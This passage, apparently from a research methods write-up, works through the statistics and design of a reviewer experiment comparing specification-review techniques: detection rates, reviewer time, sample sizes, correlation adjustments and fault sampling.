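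Accounting for reviewers' time can change which technique looks better. Suppose reading alone catches 60% of faults in two minutes per specification, while scenarios catch 75% in four. Two people could read the specification in the same four reviewer-minutes, and if their misses were independent, together they would catch 84% of the faults. Real reviewers share many misconceptions, so the figure would be lower, and two readers also raise more false alarms. But a comparison that ignored time would miss this alternative. Computing costs matter for the same reason. On DriftBench, the full set of targeted probes cost 13 times as much as the direct judge.

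Tool builders should not know the rules that produce the faults. A separate team could plant the faults after the builders have finalized their prompts and settings. That team should also remove anything that identifies the rule, such as the item names that revealed answers in an early version of the claimcheck experiment. Publishing the items afterwards, with every description and scenario the reviewers saw, would let others repeat the automatic part with newer models. The original test would then need fresh items, because the published ones could end up in training data.

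### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose one technique detects 60% of faults and another detects 75%. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements of faulty items that each technique needs is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150,

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

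Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better reviewers than others. If each reviewer judges *m* faulty items and the correlation between their judgements is *r*, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten items each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each technique then needs about 285 judgements, or 29 reviewers. Comparing back-translation, scenarios and mutation would take 87 reviewers, and adding a group that only reads the formula would bring the total to 116.

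Those figures are for a single planned comparison. Comparing all three techniques with one another takes three tests, which raises the risk of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this but raises the requirement to 38 reviewers per technique.

For faithful items, telling a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 196 independent judgements per technique, or about 373 after the same adjustment for correlation. At ten faithful items per reviewer, that is again 38 people. Each would judge 20 specifications in all. Ten specifications took 20 to 40 minutes in the follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, so a session might last 40 to 80 minutes, plus training.

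An experiment would need fewer people if every reviewer used all three techniques, because a good reviewer would raise the scores of all three and differences between people would largely cancel out. With the same correlation of 0.1, each technique needs about 150 × 0.9 = 135 judgements of faulty items. If everyone judged four faulty items with each technique, 34 reviewers would be enough for a single comparison. The saving depends on reviewers not carrying lessons from one technique to the next. Someone who has just worked through scenarios may start inventing them while reading a back-translation, which would make the two techniques look more alike than they are.

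The number of different faults matters as well as the number of people. If all 29 reviewers in a group judged the same ten faults, the experiment would measure detection of those ten accurately but provide little evidence about any others. The 285 judgements could instead cover 57 faults, with five reviewers per technique judging each. Split among four classes, that is about 14 faults per class, which would be enough to show that a technique misses nearly everything in a class, but too few to rank techniques with similar detection rates within a class.
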